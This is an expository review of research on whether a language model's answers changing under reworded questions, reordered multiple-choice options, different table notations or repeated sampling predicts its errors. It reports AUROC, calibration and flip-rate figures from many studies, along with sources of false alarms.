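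How answers are grouped also affects how well the variation among them predicts errors. Cox and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. An entropy score that treated "USA" and "The United States" as different answers had an AUROC of about 0.54, and rewording the questions did not improve it. Grouping answers by meaning raised the AUROC to 0.60 with six answers to one wording and 0.62 with answers to six wordings.

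Cox and colleagues' own score represents each answer as a list of numbers, with similar answers close together, and measures how widely the answers scatter, without sorting them into groups. Its AUROC was 0.67 for one wording and 0.70 for six. They describe these results as improvements in calibration, although AUROC does not measure calibration error.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) did test calibration in the stricter sense, using 7,731 facts, each expressed through five templates. The model assigned a probability to each of several completed statements, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and the most probable one counted as its answer.

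They compared two ways of turning the five answers into a confidence score. Plain agreement is the share of templates that lead to a given answer. Weighted agreement is the sum of the probabilities the model gave that answer under those templates, divided by five. If four of the five templates lead to the same answer, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, plain agreement is 0.8 and weighted agreement is 0.6.

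Weighted agreement predicted correctness much better than plain agreement. The researchers measured both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. For Qwen3.5-9B, weighted agreement scored 0.095 and plain agreement 0.153. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.076 and 0.110. Plain agreement did worse than a constant 0.5 in several of the smallest models, such as OPT-125M, where it scored 0.273.

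Kissling and colleagues conclude that simple agreement isn't enough to capture a model's confidence, which is fair for small models but too harsh for some larger ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, simple agreement had a better Brier score than the probability from a single template, which scored 0.130.

Weighted agreement also had a low calibration error, at 0.034 for Qwen3.5-9B compared with 0.114 for the probability from a single template. When the templates led to different answers, the researchers kept the one in which the model had the least confidence, so the two figures partly describe different answers and are not fully comparable. Weighted and plain agreement can be compared directly because both scores apply to the same answers. Unlike plain agreement, weighted agreement requires access to the model's probabilities.

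### Rewording or asking again?

A simpler approach is to skip the paraphrases and ask the same question several times with random sampling. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models. Variation in the final answer across runs separated right from wrong answers about as well as semantic entropy did, without needing a second model to judge which answers meant the same thing.

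Rewording a prompt may reveal errors that resampling misses. If a particular phrasing makes a wrong answer 95 percent likely, repeated samples will nearly always agree on it, but a different phrasing might make that answer less likely. Rewording also works with deterministic decoding, under which repeating an identical prompt should produce an identical answer.

In 2024, Gao, Zhang, Mouatadid and Das introduced SPUQ, an early method of estimating uncertainty by altering the prompt. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compared SPUQ with other methods that score several answers to a question, and found its AUROC competitive but not the highest.

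A fair comparison of rewording and resampling must use the same number of answers for each. Cox and colleagues divided a fixed total of 6 or 12 answers among different numbers of wordings, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and repeating every experiment five times. Taparia and colleagues compared one answer to each of five paraphrases with five samples from the original prompt.

| Source | Model | Questions | Answers | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, five or six wordings |
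|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 6 | 0.790 | 0.849 |
| Cox and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 12 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Cox and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 6 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Cox and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 12 | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Cox and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat | TriviaQA | 12 | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Cox and colleagues | Llama 2-Base | TriviaQA | 12 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
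| Taparia and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| Taparia and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | TriviaQA | 5 | 0.636 | 0.761 |

Rewording did better than repeatedly sampling one wording in seven of the eight rows. For GPT-3.5, six answers to six wordings were at least as informative as 12 answers to one wording. The gain was negligible for Llama 2-Base, where repeated samples from one wording already worked well.

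Cox and colleagues also tried milder changes, such as adding irrelevant tokens or altering the system message (the standing instructions that precede a question). Paraphrasing raised the AUROC most and did not lower accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's output more random, improved the AUROC but also led to more wrong answers.

Taparia and colleagues' results suggest that rewording is more useful in larger models. Within the Gemma 3 family, resampling was the better signal of error at 1 billion parameters and rewording was better at 12 and 27 billion, although neither signal improved steadily with size. Their test varied both the wording and the sampling method, since the models answered the paraphrases deterministically and the original prompt with random sampling.

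In Taparia and colleagues' test on GSM8K, variation under rewording or resampling was not a useful sign of error. The AUROC for Llama 3 8B was 0.52 with rewording and 0.53 with resampling, close to chance. For Gemma 3 27B it was 0.33 and 0.38, so answers marked right tended to vary more than answers marked wrong. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the models were confident in incorrect reasoning.

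Faulty grading is another possible explanation. The main text of their paper describes marking an answer right if it shares enough words with the reference, while the appendix describes asking a language model whether the answer and the reference imply each other. Neither method reliably checks the final number in a worked solution. Faghih and colleagues compared the numbers directly and found that, in every model they tested, grades on GSM8K differed across wordings more often when the original answer was wrong.

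Rewording adds little computation. Taparia and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, write all five paraphrases in response to a single prompt, so five answers took six calls instead of five. The extra call is an even smaller share of the total with reasoning models, where each answer may require thousands of tokens of intermediate work.

### Combining the signals

Rewording and resampling pick up partly different errors. Taparia and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions into low, middle and high groups on each measure. The model was wrong on 17 percent of the questions that were low on both and 83 percent of those that were high on both. But using both measures took ten answers per question, and the researchers did not test whether ten paraphrases alone would have predicted errors as well.

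Cox and colleagues come closer to answering that, because they kept the total at 12 answers while varying the number of wordings and the number of samples per wording. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, four wordings with three samples each gave the best AUROC, 0.874. Six wordings with two samples each gave 0.864, but repeated runs varied by about as much as the difference between these scores. With at least three or four wordings, the split between wordings and samples made little difference.

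Asking the model how confident it is may add more. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks without varying the wording. They compared agreement among samples, the model's stated confidence, and the average of the two.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
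| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two samples, the combined score had a higher AUROC than either signal alone had with eight. This is probably partly because two samples either match or differ, so agreement has only two possible values and leaves many right and wrong answers tied. Stated confidence can break some of those ties.

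Agreement across five paraphrases is coarse in the same way, so stated confidence might help there too, but Del and colleagues did not vary the wording. The direct comparisons of rewording with resampling used models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemma 3 27B, that are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. The advantage of rewording is therefore best established for factual questions and for older or smaller models.

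## Do reordered options and changed layouts expose errors too?

Reordering a question's options or changing its layout can also expose errors, although there is less evidence for this than for paraphrasing. These variants are easier to make because a program can shuffle options or convert a table to another notation without calling a second language model.

### Uncertainty and position bias

Many models have a position bias, a tendency to favour options in certain places or with certain letters. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) conjectured that this bias changes an answer when the model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right. In the margin model, position bias is the push, which can change the answer when the margin is small. The favoured position may differ from one question to the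 next.

Researchers tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They used the answer key to look for the orders of answer options in which each model did worst and best. GPT-4's accuracy varied widely with the order.

| Questions | Original order | Worst orders | Best orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 84.3% | 71.7% | 94.6% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2% | 97.3% |
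| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0% | 80.0% |
| High school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3% | 90.1% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4% | 78.2% |

Shuffling the options without an answer key would change accuracy much less. In *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images, average accuracy across five models ranged from 51.7 to 57.0 percent over five random orders. The wide ranges for GPT-4 are still informative, because the gap between its worst and best accuracy reflects how many questions it gets right in some orders and wrong in others.

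Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had no access to the models' probabilities, so their evidence of uncertainty was indirect. The accuracy gap between the worst and best orders tended to be larger on tasks where the models made more errors. But this correlation is across whole tasks, so it can't show that the order-sensitive questions within a task are the ones a model gets wrong. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, since a model that makes few errors can't have many questions that it gets wrong in only some orders.

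More than 60 percent of the questions that were order-sensitive for GPT-4 were also order-sensitive for InstructGPT. This may not mean that some questions are inherently hard, because chance alone could produce an overlap of about this size. InstructGPT's accuracy ranges imply that 43 to 74 percent of all questions were order-sensitive for it, depending on the task.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also asked the models whether more than one option was a highly probable answer. The models answered yes for over 94 percent of the order-sensitive questions. The paper gives no figure for the other questions, and a model that answered yes to nearly every question would produce the same result.

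Their evidence for position bias is stronger. They moved only the top two options, placing them far apart and then swapping them, which reproduced 22 to 63 percent of GPT-4's accuracy range. When they fixed the top two next to each other and reordered the rest, the range shrank to between 10 and 23 percent of its original size.

Reordering answer options usually changes both an option's position and its letter. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. To test the effect of letters, they kept the options in place and reversed the labels. To test the effect of position, they reversed the list but kept each option's original letter. PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to position than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, PaLM 2 changed 26 percent of its answers when only the positions changed and 16 percent when only the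 letters did.

If a model's position bias is strong enough, answer flips don't help predict its errors. WinoGrande has two options per question, and when Wei and colleagues swapped them while keeping the letters A and B in place, LLaMA-2-7B chose the same position in both versions of every question. Its answer therefore changed every time, whether it had first been right or wrong.

### Which questions flip?

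Option order still changes many answers in newer models. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions so that each option appeared once in every position. They counted a flip whenever a model did not choose the same option every time. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20 percent of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23 percent, Qwen2.5-7B on 31 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 55 percent. On grade-school science questions, where all four models were more accurate, the rates were 6, 8, 14 and 30 percent.

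In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty on a question predicts whether its answer will change when the options are reordered. They gave 41 open models questions from 12 benchmarks, with the options in their original order and in every rotation, and recorded the probability of each option letter. They measured uncertainty as the gap between the top two probabilities in the original order, with a smaller gap meaning more uncertainty. In the median combination of model and benchmark, a randomly chosen question whose answer changed had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one 85 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.85).

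Both sides of this comparison depend on the original answer, which supplies the gap and helps determine whether the question counts as a flip. Ok and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a flip only if the answers in the other rotations disagreed with one another. On questions with at least three options, the AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.819, so most of the relation remained.

The gap separated questions whose answers flipped from stable right answers (AUROC 0.88) better than from stable errors (0.70). This suggests that stable errors tended to have smaller gaps than stable right answers, so a tester who can see the model's probabilities might catch some errors that reordering misses.

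Accuracy and flip rate were also closely related across combinations of model and benchmark, with a rank correlation of −0.95. High accuracy limits the flip rate. If a model's accuracy over all rotations is A and each question has K options, the model gives K(1 − A) wrong answers per question on average. Each question that flips has at least one wrong answer, so the share of questions that flip cannot exceed K(1 − A). With four options, at most 20 percent of questions can flip at 95 percent accuracy, and the limit has no effect at 75 percent accuracy or below. Among the four-option combinations in that lower range, the correlation was still −0.88.

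One of the questions whose answer flipped shows uncertainty and position bias acting together. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off, choosing from heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered A in all four rotations, so it chose each option once. In the three rotations it got wrong, heat still received 32 to 44 percent of the probability, and the option in position A received the rest.

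The four answers tie when counted, but adding up the probabilities gives heat a clear lead because each wrong option was the favourite in only one rotation. Kissling and colleagues similarly found that weighted agreement beats plain agreement across templates.

Ok and colleagues also show how flips relate to a model's overall preference for certain letters. Suppose every question appears once in each rotation. A question whose answer stays the same contributes one answer to each letter, because the chosen option visits every position once. Any imbalance among the letters must therefore come from questions that flip. If f is each letter's share of all answers and g is its share of the answers to flipping questions, then

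SD(f) = flip rate × SD(g),

where SD is the standard deviation across letters. Suppose that 40 percent of questions flip and that A receives 40 percent of the answers to them, with the other three letters receiving 20 percent each. A's share of all answers is then 31 percent. If only 10 percent of questions flip but A receives 85 percent of the answers to them, its overall share is again 31 percent. The two models look equally biased towards A, yet reordering would raise four times as many warnings about the first.

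When Ok and colleagues corrected for each model's average letter preference, the flipped answers became less concentrated on particular letters, but the number of flips barely changed. About 3.5 percent of questions stopped flipping and 2.7 percent started. This preference therefore seems to explain which letters the flipped answers fall on better than which questions flip. That fits the conjecture that the favoured position depends on the question, although errors in estimating the preference could produce the same result.

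### Are order-dependent answers more often wrong?

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether answers that flip tend to be wrong. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,502 MMLU questions in four rotations, sampled five answers for each rotation, and took the most common of the five. When the most common answer changed with the rotation, the model's accuracy was 42 percent.

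Xi and colleagues report accuracy on the remaining questions separately for stable right and stable wrong answers, so their figures don't show how often a stable answer was right. Accuracy over all the questions was about 84 percent, so it must have been higher on the stable ones. Answers were therefore wrong 58 percent of the time when order mattered and less than 16 percent of the time when it did not. The minimum possible error rate on the order-dependent questions was only about 25 percent, since at least one of four answers must be wrong if they are not all the same.

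An answer that flips when the options are reordered may be wrong, but the flip does not identify the right one. Ok and colleagues tried to resolve flips by multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and choosing the option with the largest product. Of the questions that stopped flipping, 39 percent ended up with a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with stable errors rose by 6.2 points. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used a simpler remedy, a majority vote over ten random orders, which raised GPT-4's accuracy by at most 2 points and InstructGPT's by between 1 and 8.

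A change in procedure can also reduce flips without reducing errors. In one of Hanna and Feng's tests, the model first wrote an answer without seeing the options, and a language model then matched that answer to one of them. This lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU by 7.6 points but did not significantly change its accuracy. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason before choosing reduced flips by about the same amount and raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

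In newer closed models, reordering the options may reveal little more than repeating the question unchanged. Ok and colleagues asked three GPT models 535 MMLU questions, requesting one-letter replies. They compared pairs of calls with the same option order to pairs with different orders.

| Model | Answers that differed, same order | Answers that differed, different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
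| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering clearly changed more answers than repetition did. A tester who sees different answers after reordering therefore cannot assume that the order caused the difference. These figures count changed answers and do not measure how well either kind of change predicts errors.

### From layout as a nuisance to layout as a warning

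The first research on layout measured its effect on test scores. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives rules for generating equivalent prompt formats. If a prompt labels its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:" and separates them with two vertical bars, the rules can change the colons, the bars, the labels' capitalization or the style of any numbering, but not the labels' wording.

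Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats per task, the median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, a search through 320 formats found a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate these differences. Su and colleagues tested separators and found that the later GPT-4o was also sensitive to format.

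Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, it lost by at least 2 points in a different format 14 percent of the time. Testers therefore can't identify one good format and use it for every model.

Scores for whole tasks do not show whether a layout change can identify individual errors. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, addressed this by putting the same table into four notations (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV) and comparing a model's answers. In a table of three people with columns for name, age and city, the row for Alice looks like this in each notation:

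```
Markdown:  | Alice | 30 | New York |
HTML:      <tr><td>Alice</td><td>30</td><td>New York</td></tr>
JSON:      {"Name": "Alice", "Age": "30", "City": "New York"}
CSV:       Alice,30,New York
```

Suppose the question is how many people are over 28. Alice is 30, Bob is 25 and Charlie is 35, so the right answer is 2. The model receives the question once with each of four versions of the whole table and answers deterministically. If it replies 2, 2, 3 and 2, the majority answer is 2 and the confidence is 3/4, or 0.75. If it replies 2, 3, 3 and 1, the majority answer is 3, which is wrong, but the confidence is only 0.5. If it replies 3 every time, the confidence is 1 and the method misses the error.

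Voss tested five models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, and on TableBench, a harder set that includes numerical reasoning and data analysis. When all four notations led to the same answer, that answer was right more than 85 percent of the time. When fewer than three led to the same answer, accuracy was below 40 percent.

Voss's explanation is that a model whose answers agree has probably extracted the table's content, while one whose answers differ is relying on surface patterns. The experiments do not test this directly. Voss also notes that answers tend to agree on easier questions, which would fit the simpler explanation that these questions have larger margins.

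Averaged over models, two notations led to the same answer only 68 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Answers matched least often between JSON and CSV. None of the models is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025, so current models may be more consistent across notations.

### How format agreement compares with other signals

Voss compared format agreement with three other methods. For stated confidence, the model gave a percentage along with its answer. For self-assessment, it answered, then judged in a separate turn whether its answer was correct. For resampling, Voss randomly sampled five answers to the same prompt and measured their entropy. Each cell below gives AUROC, where higher is better, followed by calibration error, where lower is better. A dash means Voss reports no result.

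| Benchmark | Model | Stated confidence | Self-assessment | Format agreement | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | GPT-4o | 0.522 / 0.234 | – | 0.782 / 0.105 | – |
| WikiTableQuestions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.812 / 0.235 | 0.507 / 0.240 | 0.776 / 0.088 | – |
| WikiTableQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.543 / 0.292 | – | 0.753 / 0.124 | – |
| WikiTableQuestions | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 / 0.302 | 0.568 / 0.281 | 0.737 / 0.169 | 0.753 / 0.087 |
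| WikiTableQuestions | GPT-4o-mini | 0.664 / 0.300 | 0.608 / 0.282 | 0.735 / 0.165 | – |
| TableBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 / 0.316 | 0.423 / 0.179 | 0.794 / 0.132 | 0.814 / 0.109 |
| TableBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 / 0.607 | 0.623 / 0.506 | 0.852 / 0.276 | – |
| TableBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.697 / 0.586 | 0.624 / 0.502 | 0.776 / 0.295 | 0.858 / 0.145 |
| TableBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 / 0.640 | 0.699 / 0.633 | 0.776 / 0.371 | 0.829 / 0.232 |

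Format agreement had a much lower calibration error than stated confidence in every row, and a higher AUROC in all but one. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on WikiTableQuestions, where stated confidence was better at separating right from wrong answers. GPT-4o's stated confidence barely separated the two, and it averaged 99.5 percent although only 76 percent of the answers were right.

Self-assessment did worse than format agreement throughout. On TableBench, Gemini's self-assessments had an AUROC of 0.423, meaning wrong answers scored higher than right ones slightly more often than not. Yet their calibration error was lower than that of Gemini's stated confidence, so calibration error alone would again be misleading.

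Resampling did better than format agreement in all four available comparisons. On WikiTableQuestions, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. On TableBench, the difference was clear for Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.858 for resampling and 0.776 for format agreement, but smaller and less certain for the other two models.

Resampling also produced more accurate answers from Llama-3.3-70B on WikiTableQuestions. The majority answer from five samples was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the majority answer across notations. Because Voss scored each method on its own answers, the two AUROCs describe partly different sets of errors. The prompts also differed, since only the format-agreement prompt asked for a confidence score, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of notation.

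Voss argues that format agreement matches resampling with 20 percent fewer calls, four instead of five. The Llama-3.3-70B result on WikiTableQuestions supports this for AUROC, but the TableBench results do not. Counting calls may also understate the compute needed for changing formats. JSON repeats the column names in every row and HTML adds tags around every cell, so a large table can take many more tokens in those formats than in CSV.

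Format agreement predicts errors less well when fewer notations are used. For Llama-3.3-70B on WikiTableQuestions, the AUROC was 0.671 with two notations on average, 0.716 with three and 0.737 with four. Even with four notations, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer in all of them on 61 percent of the WikiTableQuestions items, and format agreement cannot rank those answers against one another. On TableBench that share was 29 percent, which may be why the AUROC was higher there.

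Combining format agreement with resampling predicted errors better than either method alone, and the gain was larger than the difference between the two methods. Using Llama-3.3-70B, Voss chose the weights for the combination on half of the WikiTableQuestions items and tested them on the other half. On the test half, the AUROC was 0.728 for agreement among formats, 0.742 for agreement among samples and 0.807 for the two together. Adding the samples' entropy raised it to 0.819.

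The combined score used nine answers per question, while the separate scores used four or five, so some of the gain may come from having more answers. Voss did not test nine random samples on their own.

### Choosing between the three kinds of variant

All three kinds of variant require one answer per version, and generating those answers takes most of the compute when a model reasons at length. The variants differ more in where they can be used and in how certain a tester can be that the question's meaning hasn't changed.

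| | Paraphrase | Option reordering | Format change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make one | A person or language model rewrites the question | A program moves the options | A program converts the layout |
| Is the meaning the same? | Usually; annotators accepted 92–98% of filtered paraphrases | Yes, unless an option refers to other options | Yes, if the content is identical |
| Where it applies | Most questions | Multiple-choice questions | Best tested on tables |
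| Evidence that it signals errors | AUROC of 0.70–0.88 on factual questions | In Qwen3-14B, 58% of order-dependent answers were wrong, compared with under 16% of the rest | AUROC of 0.74–0.85 on table questions |

The results in the last row come from different models, questions and numbers of answers, so the three can't be ranked fairly from them. That would require one study that applied all three to the same multiple-choice questions about tables.

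Paraphrases need the most checking, but reordering the options can also break a question. Among the MMLU questions that Hanna and Feng used, 78 had an option such as "all of the above". Moving that option to the top leaves "above" with nothing to refer to. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, kept the original order when one option named another by its letter. When the last option was "all of the above" or "none of the above", it shuffled only the options before it.

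Changing a table's notation keeps every cell, so of the three changes it is the least likely to alter the meaning. Other format changes need more care. For example, putting a whole question in capitals removes the difference between "US" and "us".

The number of variants matters for reordering too. Four options have 24 possible orders. When Ok and colleagues tried them all on a smaller group of models, answers to 47 percent of questions changed in at least one order, compared with 38 percent in the four rotations alone. Testing only the rotations is a reasonable shortcut, but an answer that stays the same in all four may still depend on the order.

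Testers could also vary more than one thing at a time. Most of Hu and colleagues' harmful rewrites led to a wrong answer in only one option order, so a tester who rewords a multiple-choice question without reordering its options may miss some changes in the model's answers.

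## When is a changed answer a false alarm?

A changed answer is a false alarm when it has little to do with the model's knowledge. The rewording may have changed the question, the scorer may have misread a reply, or two replies may have given the same answer in different words. Some questions have several good answers, and some answers would have changed if the tester had run the same prompt again.

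### Rewordings that change the question

Suppose a tester drops the year when rewording "Which Nobel Prize did Marie Curie win in 1911?" as "Which Nobel Prize did Marie Curie win?" A model that answers "Chemistry" to the first and "Physics" to the second has made no mistake, because Curie also won the physics prize in 1903.

An entailment check can catch this. A classifier estimates whether each question implies the other. The question with the date implies the one without it, but not vice versa, so the pair should fail. Faghih and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions and a language model's approval.

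Automatic checks work better for some kinds of rewording than for others. In *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), two language models wrote five kinds of paraphrase, and human annotators judged 4,452 of them. Among the paraphrases that an automatic filter accepted, annotators approved 93 percent of those in a more formal style, 67 percent of those that swapped in synonyms, and 43 percent of those that switched between active and passive voice. More paraphrases kept their meaning than were approved, because annotators also rejected those that sounded unnatural or made unrequested changes.

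A second judge can catch mistakes that the first one misses. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models decide what to protect, two language models separately compared 285 rewritten prompts with the originals, and 262 passed this check.

Stricter filtering removes only some of the flips. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5's approval on GSM8K, human annotators' agreement with the filter rose from 92.4 to about 97.7 percent. The share of questions whose original grade differed from the majority grade fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, from 4.1 to 2.9 percent for Qwen-3 32B and from 10.6 to 9.5 percent for Llama-3.1 8B. It rose from 17.7 to 18.8 percent for Qwen-3 0.6B.

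The three decreases are all a little over one percentage point. That is half of GPT-4.1 mini's mismatches but only a tenth of Llama-3.1 8B's, so faulty paraphrases distort the results most for models that rarely change their answers. The estimate is rough because the stricter filter also left fewer paraphrases per question, which can change the majority answer by itself. Lossless format changes, such as converting a table from CSV to JSON, largely avoid the problem of faulty paraphrases.

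### Replies that the scorer misreads

Suppose a researcher prompts a model to label a film review "positive" or "negative", and a program searches the reply for one of those words. If the model replies to a reworded prompt with "The reviewer clearly loved it", the program finds no label and records an error, although the model's judgement is the same.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found that this kind of reply is common in small models. They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts across four types of task and tested five models on them with deterministic decoding. When the prompt called for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22 percent of the replies to the variants contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng report that the other 78 percent fell outside the allowed answers. But these two figures add up to 100 percent without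 counting replies that named an allowed but wrong label, so the 78 percent may include some ordinary mistakes.

One way to avoid false alarms is to check the answer separately from its format. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, using a base prompt and three paraphrases of it. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON under both the base prompt and one of the paraphrases on only 31 percent of items. When the researchers looked for the category name anywhere in the reply, those two prompts led to the same category 94 percent of the time. In one case, the model chose the right category but left out the brackets around a list, which made the JSON invalid.

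Another remedy is to have a language model judge the replies. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with more rigid scoring across seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. On multiple-choice questions, the rigid method treated the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. With the other method, the model wrote a reply and Gemini 2.0 Flash decided whether it matched the right answer.

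With rigid scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 when the judge scored the answers. Switching from rigid scoring to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 among the four open models.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. However, their multiple-choice comparison also changed how the model answered, since rigid scoring used option probabilities while the judge read a written reply. Those probabilities depend partly on how familiar an option's wording is, so *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* proposes scoring several paraphrases of each option and keeping the highest score. Rigid scoring can also be stable. On a mathematics benchmark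 where the scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, rigid scores varied about as little as the judge's.

In Hua and colleagues' human check, annotators graded one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness still differed between templates on 27 percent of questions overall, and on 48 percent of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

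Faghih and colleagues' results also suggest that rigid scoring only partly explains changed answers. The models they tested answered factual questions in their own words, and at least three of four language-model graders had to agree on each grade. Even so, depending on the model, 21 to 47 percent of TruthfulQA questions were graded correct under some wordings and incorrect under others. Better scoring can remove large swings in average accuracy, but many individual answers still switch between right and wrong.

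A language model acting as judge introduces some error. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. When the researchers reran an identical judge prompt at temperature 0, κ was between 0.90 and 0.95. It was about 0.7 when they reworded the prompt equivalently, and below 0.6 when they replaced the label names with neutral codes, although the definitions had not changed.

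There may be no generally reliable way to word a judge's prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features of their wording and found no feature that consistently made different models' scores agree more. Testers can at least use the same judge prompt for every variant, as Faghih and colleagues did, so that the effect of a change in the judge's instructions isn't mistaken for a change in the answer.

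### Answers that only look different

Someone without an answer key has to compare the model's replies with one another. A program that compares them raises a false alarm if it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, and it misses a real change if it treats "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" as the same answer.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested widely used tools on 1,000 pairs of answers each and found both mistakes. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact. Entailment classifiers gave an average of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers when one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a longer sentence naming Paris as the French capital.

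Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to compare answers to a given question. Llama-3.1-8B answered each training question several times, and another model marked the answers right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question served as a matching pair, and a right and a wrong answer served as a non-matching pair. For each right answer, training minimised the penalty

max(0, s₋ − s₊ + 0.2),

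where s₊ is its similarity to another right answer and s₋ its similarity to a wrong one. If s₊ is 0.6 and s₋ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. It reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.2.

The new encoder made disagreement a better sign of error. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The best method that used the encoder reached 0.759, or 0.742 when the encoder was given the answers without the question. Comparing 20 answers took about 0.03 seconds instead of more than a second.

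The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the baseline score was well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy. Hoche and colleagues resampled answers to an unchanged prompt, so they did not test the encoder on reworded questions. The encoder should help there too, since the answers need the same kind of comparison.

### Questions with more than one good answer

"Who won the World Cup in 2023?" has at least three correct answers: Spain in women's football, Australia in men's cricket and South Africa in men's rugby. If a model answers about football for one wording and cricket for another, its answer will change even if it can give all three results correctly. The tester can name the sport in each wording and ask again. If the answers stop changing, the ambiguity was probably responsible.

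Even a clear opinion question may have no single right answer. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". The three most consistent models gave their majority answer about 90 percent of the time.

Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. One question was whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase was whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who favours grants for poorer students but not free tuition for everyone could answer no to the first and yes to the second. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase by hand and adjusted about 7 percent of them, but this one remained in the published set.

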